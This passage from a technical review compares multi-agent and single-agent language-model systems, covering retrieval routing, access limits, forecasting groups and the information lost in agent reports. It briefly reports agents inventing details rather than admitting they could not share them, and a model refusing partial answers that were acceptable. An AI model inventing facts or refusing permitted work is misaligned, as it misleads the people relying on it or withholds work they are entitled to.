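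A second round of searches can fix this, but only if the accounts agent mentions the purchase in its report. Another remedy is to let the agents message one another while they work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, covers both subagents that only return results and sessions that can exchange messages. Messages use tokens and can also distract the agents, as happened in the early Research system when agents sent one another too many updates.

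Finally, a coordinator may mistake an agent's silence for a completed check. Suppose a report on the manufacturer's finances doesn't mention lawsuits. Let $p$ be the probability, before any report, that there is a serious lawsuit, $d$ the chance that an agent that looks for it will find it, and $q$ the chance that the agent looked. If agents always report a lawsuit that they find and never invent one, the probability of a lawsuit after a silent report is

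$$\frac{p(1 - qd)}{1 - pqd}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.9$, silence from an agent that certainly looked reduces the probability from 20% to about 2%. The probability falls only to 12% if there is an even chance that the agent looked, and it stays at 20% if the agent did not look. A list of the agent's searches would show whether it looked. It should also show how hard the agent tried, because Wong and colleagues found that agents often gave up after a failed search when they could have tried another.

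### Groups compared with single agents

A fair comparison between a group of agents and a single agent must give both the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave each design the same tools, instructions and total amount of computation, so the agents in a group had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

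Their groups came in four designs. A *centralised* group has a coordinator that directs the other agents and checks their work. In a *decentralised* group, the agents discuss the task as equals. A *hybrid* group has a coordinator but also allows some direct discussion between the other agents. In an *independent* group, the agents have no contact, and the system simply joins their answers together. The table gives the average success rates.

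| Task | Single agent | Centralised group | Best group design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% (centralised) |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 32% | 35% (decentralised) |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | 62% | 66% (decentralised) |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
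| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

Dividing the work helped greatly with financial analysis, where the centralised group scored 81% higher than the single agent in relative terms. One agent examined news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations. The single agent worked through the same kinds of source in turn and covered none in much depth.

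For the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object in three steps. The centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. The group used part of its budget on messages about unnecessary work. Independent groups did worst on these tasks, with a success rate of 17%.

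Averaged over all tasks and group designs, groups scored 0.3% below single agents, but results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse. The small differences in the table are weak evidence, especially for software faults and command-line tasks, where each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the software and command-line tasks, this rule matched the results for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. But on financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and reached 79% in centralised groups, so a coordinator that followed the rule strictly would have missed one of the largest gains in the study. The statistical effect behind the threshold is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. How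 well a question divides into subtasks seems to be a better guide to whether more agents will help.

A coordinator can also help a group use what it has already found. Kim and colleagues measured *context omission*, in which an agent fails to use earlier information that it needs for the current step. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent groups and 8.3% for centralised ones. These figures cover only the use of evidence the group already has, so they do not show whether the coordinator sent agents to look for the rest.

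Single agents do better on questions that require a chain of facts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five group designs while holding constant the number of *thinking tokens*, the text a model produces as it reasons towards an answer. In the design most like Anthropic's Research system, a planner proposes subtasks, several agents solve them in parallel and another agent combines the results. With 1,000 thinking tokens, this design answered 36.9% of questions correctly on average, compared with 41.8% for the single agent. With 10,000, it answered 39.9% correctly and the single agent 42.6%, while a debate between two agents reached 42.0%. Most group designs beat the single agent only when the budget was 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

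The group and the single agent nevertheless did not always fail on the same questions. Tran and Kiela examined 1,175 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing a single agent with a group whose members worked in sequence. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the group was right on 72. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 39% of the time, compared with 33% for the single agent. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes helped it find the answer but also sometimes distracted it from the question. In 23 cases, the correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer.

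Broad collection of facts favours groups, at least when they may spend more. On WideSearch, Wong and colleagues gave each of seven models the same requests twice, once as a single agent and once as a main agent with parallel subagents. They scored the individual cells of each table with the *F1 score*,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of reported cells that are correct, and the recall $R$ is the share of required cells that the agent reported correctly. All seven models scored higher as groups, by between 3.0 and 6.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 57.9 to 62.2, but its groups made 27.6 searches per request and its single agents only 8.2. When Wong and colleagues took the best of four attempts by the single agent, it scored 66.7, although choosing the best attempt required the answer key.

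Recall was much lower than precision, so the agents failed mainly by leaving things out. Even the best group produced a table with no missing or wrong cells in only 5.1% of attempts, compared with 20% for people working alone. These scores come from 2025 models, and developers have since designed groups specifically for this kind of search. *WideSeek-R1*, for example, trains its agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. *A-MapReduce* (2026) adapts a standard method in which many computers process separate pieces of data and then combine the results.

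When all the evidence fits easily into one context, dividing it among agents gains little. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests of August 2026, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, when the facts known to all four favoured the wrong one. A single agent that received all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in 17% to 36%.

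Larger groups are not necessarily better. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent is lowest at around eight agents, beyond which coordination overhead outweighs the savings. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes accepted into the shared code fell steeply as the group grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but mostly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high rate of accepted changes. Agents that never touch each other's work would be a poor model for answering a question whose parts affect one another.

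### Why division can beat a real reader

An ideal reader of all the evidence can never do worse than a group that passes on messages about it, because the reader could always write the same messages and then decide as the group would. Tran and Kiela point out that this guarantee fails for a model that makes imperfect use of what it reads. Let $C$ be all the evidence, $M$ the messages that a group derives from it and $\tilde{C}$ the part of the evidence that a real model effectively uses. If $P_e(X)$ is the lowest possible probability of error for someone who sees only $X$, then

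$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M) \quad\text{and}\quad P_e(C) \le P_e(\tilde{C}).$$

Neither inequality determines whether $P_e(M)$ or $P_e(\tilde{C})$ is smaller. The group has the lower error probability if its messages preserve more of the relevant information than the single model takes in.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a single agent reading a thousand pages has a 70% chance of noticing an important fact. If five agents read 200 pages each, the chance that one of them notices it is 95%. If that agent reports the fact 90% of the time, and the coordinator uses the report 95% of the time, the fact reaches the conclusion with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 81%, which is still higher than the single agent's 70%.

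Suppose the answer depends on two facts in different parts, and neither looks important by itself, so each agent reports its fact only 40% of the time. If these events are independent, the group's conclusion includes both facts with probability $(0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.95)^2$, or about 13%. The single agent notices both with probability $0.7^2$, or 49%. The group is therefore better than the single agent at finding one obvious fact but much worse at finding a connection between two facts.

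Models read long inputs less reliably than short ones. Tran and Kiela cite research from 2024 and 2025 which found that models can miss information because of its position in a long text, and that they become less reliable as the text grows. According to another study they cite, length alone harms performance even when the model retrieves the relevant passage perfectly. Epoch AI gives the example of LoCoDiff, a programming test in which long stretches of nearly identical code can confuse models. The idealised transformers in the theory of communication have none of these difficulties, which is one reason a single agent may perform worse in practice than in theory.

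Tran and Kiela damaged the input of Qwen3-30B, a small open model from Alibaba, to see how badly a single agent must read before a group does better. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a group working in sequence. At 50% the two were closer, and at 70% the group was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar result. But when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout, though by a smaller margin.

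That last result matters most for divided evidence, because the irrelevant text in a long file is usually readable sentences rather than random words. It suggests that a moderate amount of irrelevant text is not enough to justify using a group of agents. The experiment used one small model and a limited number of added sentences, so it cannot settle the question for very long inputs.

Anthropic's recent advice to developers is consistent with this. *Building agents* (October 2026) recommended that many businesses merge subagents back into a single agent. Anthropic had compared designs for several large customers. A single agent that loaded specialised instructions, or *skills*, only when needed often produced better results than either a group of subagents or an agent with every instruction in one prompt. It was often cheaper and faster too. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs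 ab* (2026) reports that one unnamed customer roughly doubled its speed.

Many of these customers had built one subagent for each department, so the system copied the company's organisation chart. But a single customer problem can involve several departments. A late delivery, for instance, may involve an unpaid invoice, a shipping error and a return. KIberblick's summary adds that details are lost whenever one agent hands work to another, and that each team tests its own subagent while nobody measures the overall result. Every subagent can therefore pass its tests even when the customer receives the wrong answer.

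Anthropic still uses subagents for its Research system. It recommends them when an overfull context measurably worsens a single agent's work, when the agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions, and when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts. A developer can test for the first condition by giving questions with known answers to a single agent with all the files, and then to a group with the same budget. The questions can include some whose answers depend on facts from different files, because a test made up only of separate facts would favour the group and miss the omissions that dividing the files creates.

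Once a task is done, the system can discard the subagent's context. Anything the subagent read but left out of its report is then lost, unless the coordinator has enough information to send another agent back to the source.

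## Giving each agent its own sources

A coordinator can also ask several agents the same question and give each one different documents to answer from. Such systems usually depend on *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to a query and adds them to a model's input. Developers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*.

*Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual retrieval steps. The software splits documents into passages and turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts each query the same way and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings. A slower model, the *reranker*, may then compare each fetched passage with the query and reorder the results. The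 language model reads only the top few passages (15 in the paper's experiments).

A passage can therefore be in the collection and still not reach any agent. Suppose a regulator withdraws the infusion pumps' safety certificate in a notice that gives the certificate's number but not the pump's name. A search for the pump by name may rank this notice below hundreds of passages that name the pump. If that happens in every index, adding agents that run the same query won't find the notice. An agent that had read the certificate could search for its number.

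How developers divide the sources affects what evidence the group misses. With one agent per document, each retrieved document gets a close reading, but a correction never reaches the agent that holds the claim it corrects. One agent reports that a certificate is valid, another reports that certificate 4471 was withdrawn, and neither can connect the two reports. One agent per database keeps related records together, but the coordinator may never query the regulator's database. If each organisation searches its own files, the coordinator sees only what that organisation's software ranked highest. When agents have different access rights, one may be allowed to read the withdrawal notice but not to share it.

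### Choosing which sources to search

*Federated search* sends a query to several sources and merges the results. Querying every source is slow, so Dhasade and colleagues built RAGRoute, a small neural network that predicts which sources are relevant. It bases each prediction on the query, the average embedding of the source's documents and the source's identity. They tested it on medical questions (MIRAGE), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and a benchmark for federated search (FeB4RAG), which has no answer key.

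| | MIRAGE | MMLU | FeB4RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources queried, on average | 2.98 of 4 | 1.93 of 10 | 9.20 of 13 |
| Share of relevant sources selected (recall) | 83.4% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Correct answers, all sources | 67.0% | 77.1% | – |
| Correct answers, RAGRoute's selection | 65.6% | 76.1% | – |
| Correct answers, random selection | 65.0% | 71.7% | – |
| Correct answers, no documents | 60.6% | 73.4% | – |

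RAGRoute missed about one relevant source in six on the first two tests, but its answers were only about one percentage point less accurate than when it searched every source. The selected sources could probably often substitute for the missed ones. On MMLU, answers were worse with documents from randomly chosen sources than with no documents.

The recall figures depend on what counts as relevant. On MIRAGE and MMLU, the search took the 50 closest passages from each source, and a source counted as relevant if any of its passages were among the 15 left after reranking. If the regulator's notice came 51st in its own database, leaving out that database would not lower the recall. On FeB4RAG, a language model judged relevance, but again only for passages the search had found.

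Recall also measures the share of needed sources that are selected, not the share of questions that get all their sources. If a question needs two sources and the router selects each independently with a probability of 83%, it selects both only 69% of the time. *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a more lenient measure, which records a "hit" if at least one selected source contains some of the evidence, so a system could score 100% without ever finding all the evidence it needs.

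A stricter measure is how often a search finds every document a question requires. *QueryFlow* (2026) reports how often all the required documents were among the top ten results for 4,596 questions. For questions that need four documents, an earlier method succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 50% for QueryFlow, which adapts its query as it searches. Overall, QueryFlow found every required document for 434 questions where the earlier method had not, but missed at least one for 86 where the earlier method had found them all.

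Even querying every source does not guarantee that each can contribute. In a simulation by Shams Saryazd and Gandomi (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ten medical sources each returned their eight best passages, and software merged these into a final list of eight. It used *reciprocal rank fusion*, which scores a passage $d$ by adding up

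$$\frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_i(d)}$$

over the sources $i$ that returned it. No passage was in two sources, so the ten first-ranked passages tied at 1/61, ahead of all the second-ranked ones at 1/62. The software broke the tie by the order in which it had added the passages, and the same two sources lost every time. Nothing in them could reach the model, however relevant it was, and neither could any other source's second-best passage. A coordinator can avoid this by comparing the passages themselves, as a reranker does, instead of their ranks.

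### Evidence that an agent may not read or pass on

Access limits can cause omissions even when every part of the system works as designed. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 tasks built from synthetic business documents, each with six documents and one that could change the answer. In 58 of the tasks, the agent lacked permission to read material evidence. In one task, the agent must decide whether a company should go ahead with a transaction involving Westbridge MedTech. The documents it may read support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability, and the correct answer given all the documents is to block the deal.

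Tallam's main measure is how often a system presents an incomplete answer as complete without correctly reporting the gap. A simple program that always answered from the permitted documents and never mentioned missing ones did this in all 58 tasks, as its design guaranteed. Real models did much better. On the 21 incomplete tasks about business deals, Claude Haiku did this six times, GPT-4o once and three other models never. On the tasks about security incidents, Haiku was too cautious and refused to answer in 21% of the cases where a partial answer would have been acceptable.

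The models had some help in the Westbridge task, because one of the permitted documents states that restricted material has been excluded. Many search systems remove forbidden documents from the results, so the agent sees no sign that they exist. The search software could notify the coordinator that it removed something, but even that may reveal a secret, such as the existence of a legal investigation.

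Combining evidence is harder still when an agent may read it but not repeat it. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 100 joint tasks, such as scheduling, where each agent had private information and rules about what it could reveal. When GPT-5.1 started the conversation, pairs met all of a task's requirements 71.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% without privacy rules. They met the requirements while following the privacy rules only 54.3% of the time.

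Some agents were so vague that their partners could not use what they said. Others invented details instead of admitting that they could not share the real ones, and these inventions accounted for 41% of the task failures that Park and colleagues sampled. A coordinator can ask again after a refusal, but it may have no reason to doubt an invented delivery date. The effect of the rules varied. When Llama or Qwen started the conversation, the share of fully completed tasks rose slightly under the rules, while the average share of requirements met fell.

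Other experiments also found that agents kept more secrets when they shared less information overall. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios that agents could solve without any privacy breach. To schedule a meeting, for example, they need to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Giving each user's data to a separate agent greatly reduced breaches, largely because the agents shared less overall, but the agents also became less useful. In *MAGPIE* (2025), groups that leaked more private information tended to complete more of their task, which fits the same pattern but is only a correlation.

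Every *PiSAs* scenario can be solved without a privacy breach, so the agents' judgement caused these omissions, not the privacy rules. In other cases, the rules do forbid sharing the decisive fact. The coordinator then needs a person or an agent with wider access to check the conclusion.

### One agent for each document

When retrieved documents disagree, a model that reads them all together may favour whatever most of them say. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, a method designed to prevent this. It gives each document to a separate agent, which answers the question from that document alone. An aggregator model compares the answers and writes a summary explaining its reasoning. The agents read the summary and may revise their answers. This repeats until no agent changes its answer, up to a limit of three rounds.

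One example question in the MADAM-RAG paper is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor with the same name, and a third gives the false date 1998. The right response includes both true dates and leaves out the false one. If most of the documents were about the basketball player, a single agent reading them all could easily leave out the professor, but MADAM-RAG gives the professor's document its own agent.

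Wang and colleagues tested three models from 2024. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. In the table, the first figure is for a single model that read all the documents together, and the second is for MADAM-RAG.

| Model | False information (FaithEval) | Ambiguous names (AmbigDocs) | Both, plus irrelevant text (RAMDocs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
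| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

The gains are large when the documents have one kind of problem, but only 1.8 to 5.8 points on RAMDocs, which is closest to a real search. MADAM-RAG still failed on about two thirds or more of the RAMDocs questions. It also uses far more computation. A RAMDocs question has 5.5 documents on average, so three rounds take about 20 model calls, while the single reader takes one.

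MADAM-RAG coped better than the single reader when one valid answer had more supporting documents than another. When Wang and colleagues added up to three documents with the same false answer, all methods became much less accurate, although MADAM-RAG remained the best. The aggregator made answers more precise but tended to reduce recall slightly, because it sometimes removed a valid answer that an agent had found. Wang and colleagues prefer this to repeating misinformation, but for a hospital asking about safety problems, a missing answer could be the worse error.

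These tests also favour one agent per document because each useful document contains an answer by itself. Neither the Gdańsk note nor the Lyon certificate does, so the agents reading them could both report no problem, and the debate would end after a round in which nobody changed an answer.

### Shared and private documents in forecasting

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should divide evidence among agents even when every agent could read all of it. Agents with identical documents tend to make the same mistakes, so discussion only strengthens their shared opinion. The paper's system, InfoDelphi, gives the agents some documents in common and others that only one agent receives.

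The test of InfoDelphi used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Each question came with up to 30 documents, each cut to 500 characters. InfoDelphi ranks these with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. It gives the top half to all three agents and deals out the rest one at a time. With 30 documents, each agent gets 15 shared and 5 private ones.

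In the first round, each agent gives a probability and its reasons. In the second, it sees its own documents again together with the other agents' probabilities and reasons, and gives a new probability. The system then averages the three on a log-odds scale, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, with more weight for forecasts further from 50%:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat p) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \operatorname{logit}(p_j)}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = |\operatorname{logit}(p_j)|.$$

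If two agents estimate 60% and the third estimates 5%, the combined estimate is about 10%, whereas a simple average would be 42%. An agent with decisive private evidence can outweigh the others, but so can one that is confidently wrong.

Li and colleagues measure accuracy mainly with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, InfoDelphi scored 0.178 and was on the right side of 50% for 77.9% of the questions. A debate among agents that each had every document scored 0.202. A single agent that reasoned step by step over all the documents scored 0.216, which is worse than the 0.201 it scored with no documents.

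The next table shows what happened when Li and colleagues changed one feature of InfoDelphi at a time.

| Version | Brier score | Right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard InfoDelphi | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Private documents dealt at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Equal weights for all agents | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| Three rounds | 0.196 | 75.7% |
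| One round, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Probabilities exchanged without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

The score of 0.178 comes from a single run. The standard system averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so every version from the second row to the sixth is within one standard deviation of that average. The version in which all agents shared all documents was only 0.004 worse than the average, so the evidence that keeping documents private helps is weak. The evidence that discussion with reasons helps is stronger, and discussion also improved the average scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 (from 0.184 to 0.163) and Llama 4 Scout (from 0.209 to 0.204).

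One question shows how private evidence can matter. Three agents estimated the probability that buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of the cryptocurrency Monad. Two had read misleading reports of record demand and put it at 97% and 93%. The third had the official sale page, which showed $276 million, and estimated 1%. After reading its reasons in the discussion, the others also moved to 1%.

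Another question was whether a Google model would be released *on* November 28, 2025. All three agents knew it had been released on November 18, but they first misread "on" as "by" and corrected themselves in the second round. Private documents did not contribute to that improvement. A third question was whether the price of Ethereum would reach $4,600 in a certain week. The highest price in any retrieved document was $4,591.44, so the agents agreed on a 2% probability, but the price had briefly passed $4,600.

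The retrieved documents sometimes contained the answer. For a question about another cryptocurrency sale, one agent cited a Polymarket page showing that the answer was no. Any such leak makes the scores harder to interpret, because an agent that finds the answer is not forecasting it.

### Do less correlated errors make a better group?

Li and colleagues support their design with a formula for how closely the agents' errors are related. They assume that agent $j$'s error has a part due to the shared documents and a part due to its private ones,

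$$\epsilon_j = \rho\,\epsilon^{\text{pub}} + (1-\rho)\,\epsilon_j^{\text{priv}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of documents that everyone receives. If all these components are independent, with variances $\sigma^2_{\text{pub}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{priv}}$, the correlation between two agents' errors is

$$r = \frac{\rho^2\sigma^2_{\text{pub}}}{\rho^2\sigma^2_{\text{pub}} + (1-\rho)^2\sigma^2_{\text{priv}}}.$$

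With half the documents shared and equal variances, $r$ is 0.5. With all of them shared, it is 1.

Lower correlation is useful only if each agent's own errors don't grow too much. When three agents have no consistent bias and each has error variance $v$, the variance of their average forecast is

$$\frac{v\,(1 + 2r)}{3}.$$

This equals $v$ when $r = 1$, and two thirds of $v$ when $r = 0.5$. If dividing the documents lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.5, it therefore helps only if it raises each agent's error variance by less than 50%. If that variance doubles because the agents lack important documents, the group's error variance is a third higher than before.

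The formula hides this risk because its definition of the errors implies that taking documents away from an agent halves its error variance. With equal variances, an agent that receives every document has error variance $\sigma^2$, while an agent in the half-shared design has $\sigma^2/4 + \sigma^2/4 = \sigma^2/2$. A real model may do better with fewer documents, as GPT-5.4 mini did with none, but then the group gains both because each agent has less to confuse it and because the agents differ.

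Li and colleagues found that the agents' forecasts varied 1.7 times as much with divided documents as with identical ones, but forecasts can also vary more because some agents have become worse at forecasting. Private documents did not reliably preserve the disagreement. When the system dealt the documents at random, discussion removed about 90% of the variation between forecasts, about as much as when every agent had all the documents.

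They also argue that agents that exchange only probabilities can only lose information about the outcome. This is true of all the estimates taken together, if the agents compute the new ones from nothing but the old ones. Writing $I$ for the information that the estimates carry about the outcome $y$,

$$I\big(y;\, p^{(2)}_1, p^{(2)}_2, p^{(2)}_3\big) \;\le\; I\big(y;\, p^{(1)}_1, p^{(1)}_2, p^{(1)}_3\big).$$

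But the argument fails when Li and colleagues apply it to each agent separately. If one agent knows nothing and says 50%, and another has conclusive evidence and says 99%, the first can learn a great deal from the second's estimate. The agents in InfoDelphi also see their documents again in the second round. Another agent's surprising 1% might lead an agent to notice a sentence it had overlooked, so even the joint estimates could improve. In practice they did not improve, and exchanging probabilities alone scored 0.211, about the same as no discussion.

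### When agents reason outside their part

A group may seem to have combined its evidence when an agent has in fact gone beyond the evidence it was given. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, looked for this in a logic puzzle about four houses, each with an owner, a colour, a pet and a drink. One agent had rules about which features go together, another about neighbouring houses, and the third about what is impossible. The agents shared a list of the remaining possibilities, and a coordinator chose which agent to ask next.

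Language-model agents solved the puzzle. When Osama and colleagues replaced them with programs that drew only the conclusions their own rules supported, the group got stuck. In the successful runs, 4 of 36 checked steps broke the rules of the division when the agents' own rules were written in ordinary language, and 12 of 63 did when those rules were written in the style of a programming language. They suggest that the apparent teamwork may partly depend on such steps.

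The experiment does not establish that, because the group could have solved the puzzle without them. The shared facts put Bob and Carol in the second and third houses, and the third agent knows that David is not in the first, so it can put Alice in the first house and David in the fourth. The first agent knows that Alice's house is red, and the agents can work out the rest using only their own rules and what is already on the shared list. The rule-bound programs also solved the puzzle once Osama and colleagues added checks on the coordinator's plans, so they may have got stuck earlier because the coordinator chose the wrong agents to ask. The count of violations also includes harmless steps, such as ruling out a possibility that had already been eliminated.

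In retrieval, agents can more easily go beyond their own share of the evidence, by remembering the answer from training. GPT-4o mini answered 31% of the FaithEval questions correctly with no documents, and only 21% when it read all the documents together. To check whether a group combines its sources, a developer can run the same questions without any documents, and then with one decisive document removed. If the group still answers correctly without the only document that supports the answer, its success is no evidence that the agents passed on that document's contents.

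## What is lost when agents send reports instead of evidence

An agent that reads the decisive document still has to get its contents to the coordinator, usually in a report, which may be a few paragraphs, a completed form or a single probability. If a worker's computation never reaches the writer of the final verdict, *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes it as "lost even though it happened". In simple cases, researchers can calculate how much information a given kind of report loses even when every agent completes it perfectly.

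### Why a report cannot add information

An ideal reader of all the evidence could write the agents' reports itself, so it can't do worse than a coordinator that has only the reports. This is true even if the agents make random choices as they write, because the reader could make random choices too.

Information theorists call this the *data processing inequality*. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $U$ the evidence and $M$ the reports. The *entropy* $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the answer is. It is zero if the answer is certain and one bit if the answer depends on a fair coin. The *mutual information* $I(Y;U) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U)$ is the average amount by which knowing $U$ reduces that uncertainty. The information in the evidence and the reports together can be split in two ways:

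$$I(Y; U, M) = I(Y;U) + I(Y; M \mid U) = I(Y;M) + I(Y; U \mid M).$$

The agents wrote the reports from the evidence alone, so someone who has the evidence learns nothing more about the answer from the reports, and $I(Y; M \mid U)$ is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so

$$I(Y;U) - I(Y;M) = I(Y; U \mid M) \ge 0.$$

The difference is the amount that the evidence could still tell someone who has already read the reports.

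*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stronger result from the statistician David Blackwell. A *garbling* of some evidence is anything that someone with no other information about the answer could produce from it, with or without random steps. Blackwell proved that an ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the original evidence as with a garbling of it, whatever the decision and however serious the possible mistakes. The converse also holds, so if neither of two reports is a garbling of the other, each is more useful for some decision. Votes, averages and debates are all garblings of the agents' combined evidence, so none can beat an ideal decision-maker who has all of that evidence.

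The inequality applies only if the agents add no evidence of their own. An agent that remembers a relevant fact from training, or runs another search while writing its report, may tell the coordinator something that was not in $U$. The inequality also assumes ideal readers. According to *PACE* (2026), the argument carries over to real systems only if the single agent and the group have the same total reasoning budget and the single agent doesn't reason worse as its context gets longer. Tran and Kiela damaged their model's input and found that a group can overtake a single agent that fails to take in the evidence it has.

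### How much a probability leaves out

A coordinator might ask each agent for the probability that the answer is yes. Such reports are short and easy to combine. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) measure what is lost when agents send only these probabilities. They score predictions by *logarithmic loss*, which is $-\ln p$ if the prediction gave probability $p$ to what happened. A confident mistake therefore has a high loss. The lowest average loss achievable with a body of evidence is the entropy of the answer given that evidence.

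The reporting loss is the difference between the best average loss with the agents' probabilities and the best average loss with their evidence:

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U) = I(Y; U \mid S, P).$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, either yes or no, and $S$ is the shared evidence. $U = (U_1, \dots, U_n)$ is the private evidence of the $n$ agents, and $P = (P_1, \dots, P_n)$ is their probabilities. Each $P_i$ is the exact probability of yes given $S$ and $U_i$, so the loss does not come from any agent's mistake. The two expressions are equal because anyone who has $S$ and $U$ could calculate $P$ and would learn nothing from being told it.

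In Chu and Shen's main example, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the supplier delivered. There are two equally likely types, and the type ordered is independent of the type delivered. The agent with the order can't tell whether the delivery matches, so it honestly reports a 50% chance. The other agent also reports 50%. The coordinator receives the same two numbers in all four possible cases, though the connectors match in only two of them. If the agents had named the connector types instead, the coordinator would have known whether they matched. The reporting loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 natural units (*nats*). This equals one bit, which is all the information in the answer. The two connector types are complements, like the two coins in the closed box.

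The experiment adds two more requirements. The order and the product each specify one of two connectors, one of two capacities and one of two temperature ratings. The product is compatible if the connectors match and its capacity and temperature ratings are at least as high as the order requires. Chu and Shen used four of the 64 possible combinations to develop the test and the other 60 to score it. They tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and a small Google model, Gemma 4.

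When the agents sent probabilities and a fixed formula combined them, the result was correct in 44 of the 60 cases with each of the three models. When the system instead forwarded the underlying specifications to a model to decide, the model was correct in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so more careful agents would not have helped.

The coordinator's 44 correct answers are two fewer than it would get by ignoring every report and always answering "incompatible", which is right for 46 of the 64 combinations because only 18 are compatible. The combined probabilities also give 46 correct answers, so they don't improve on that baseline, but they help the coordinator judge how confident to be. It can distinguish orders that half of the possible products would satisfy from orders that only one in eight would.

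To test whether the formula predicts intermediate losses, Chu and Shen built a task in which two agents each have an unreliable sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits' sum is even gives a further clue, but neither digit is informative alone. Across nine versions of the task, the reporting loss ranged from zero to 0.693 nats. The 27-billion-parameter model's additional loss from using probabilities instead of facts was within 0.020 nats of the predicted loss.

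The smaller Qwen model followed the prediction much less closely. Across three versions, the predicted loss fell from 0.393 to 0.074 nats, but the measured penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.375, even with invalid answers excluded. The model estimated its own probabilities less accurately as the sensors became more reliable, and it also made mistakes when it had all the facts. The formula therefore gives the loss caused by the form of the report, and a weak model adds its own errors to that loss.

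### When probabilities are enough

Agents lose nothing by reporting probabilities instead of evidence if their private evidence is *conditionally independent*, meaning that someone who already knew the answer and the shared evidence would learn nothing about one agent's private evidence from another's. Readings from separate instruments with unrelated errors meet this condition. The two connector types do not, because anyone who knew that the connectors match could infer one type from the other.

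Even then, the coordinator must not count the shared evidence several times. Every agent has already used it in calculating its own probability. The correction, which Robert Bordley published in 1982, is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(Y{=}1 \mid S, U) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{logit} P_i \;-\; (n-1)\operatorname{logit} \Pr(Y{=}1 \mid S).$$

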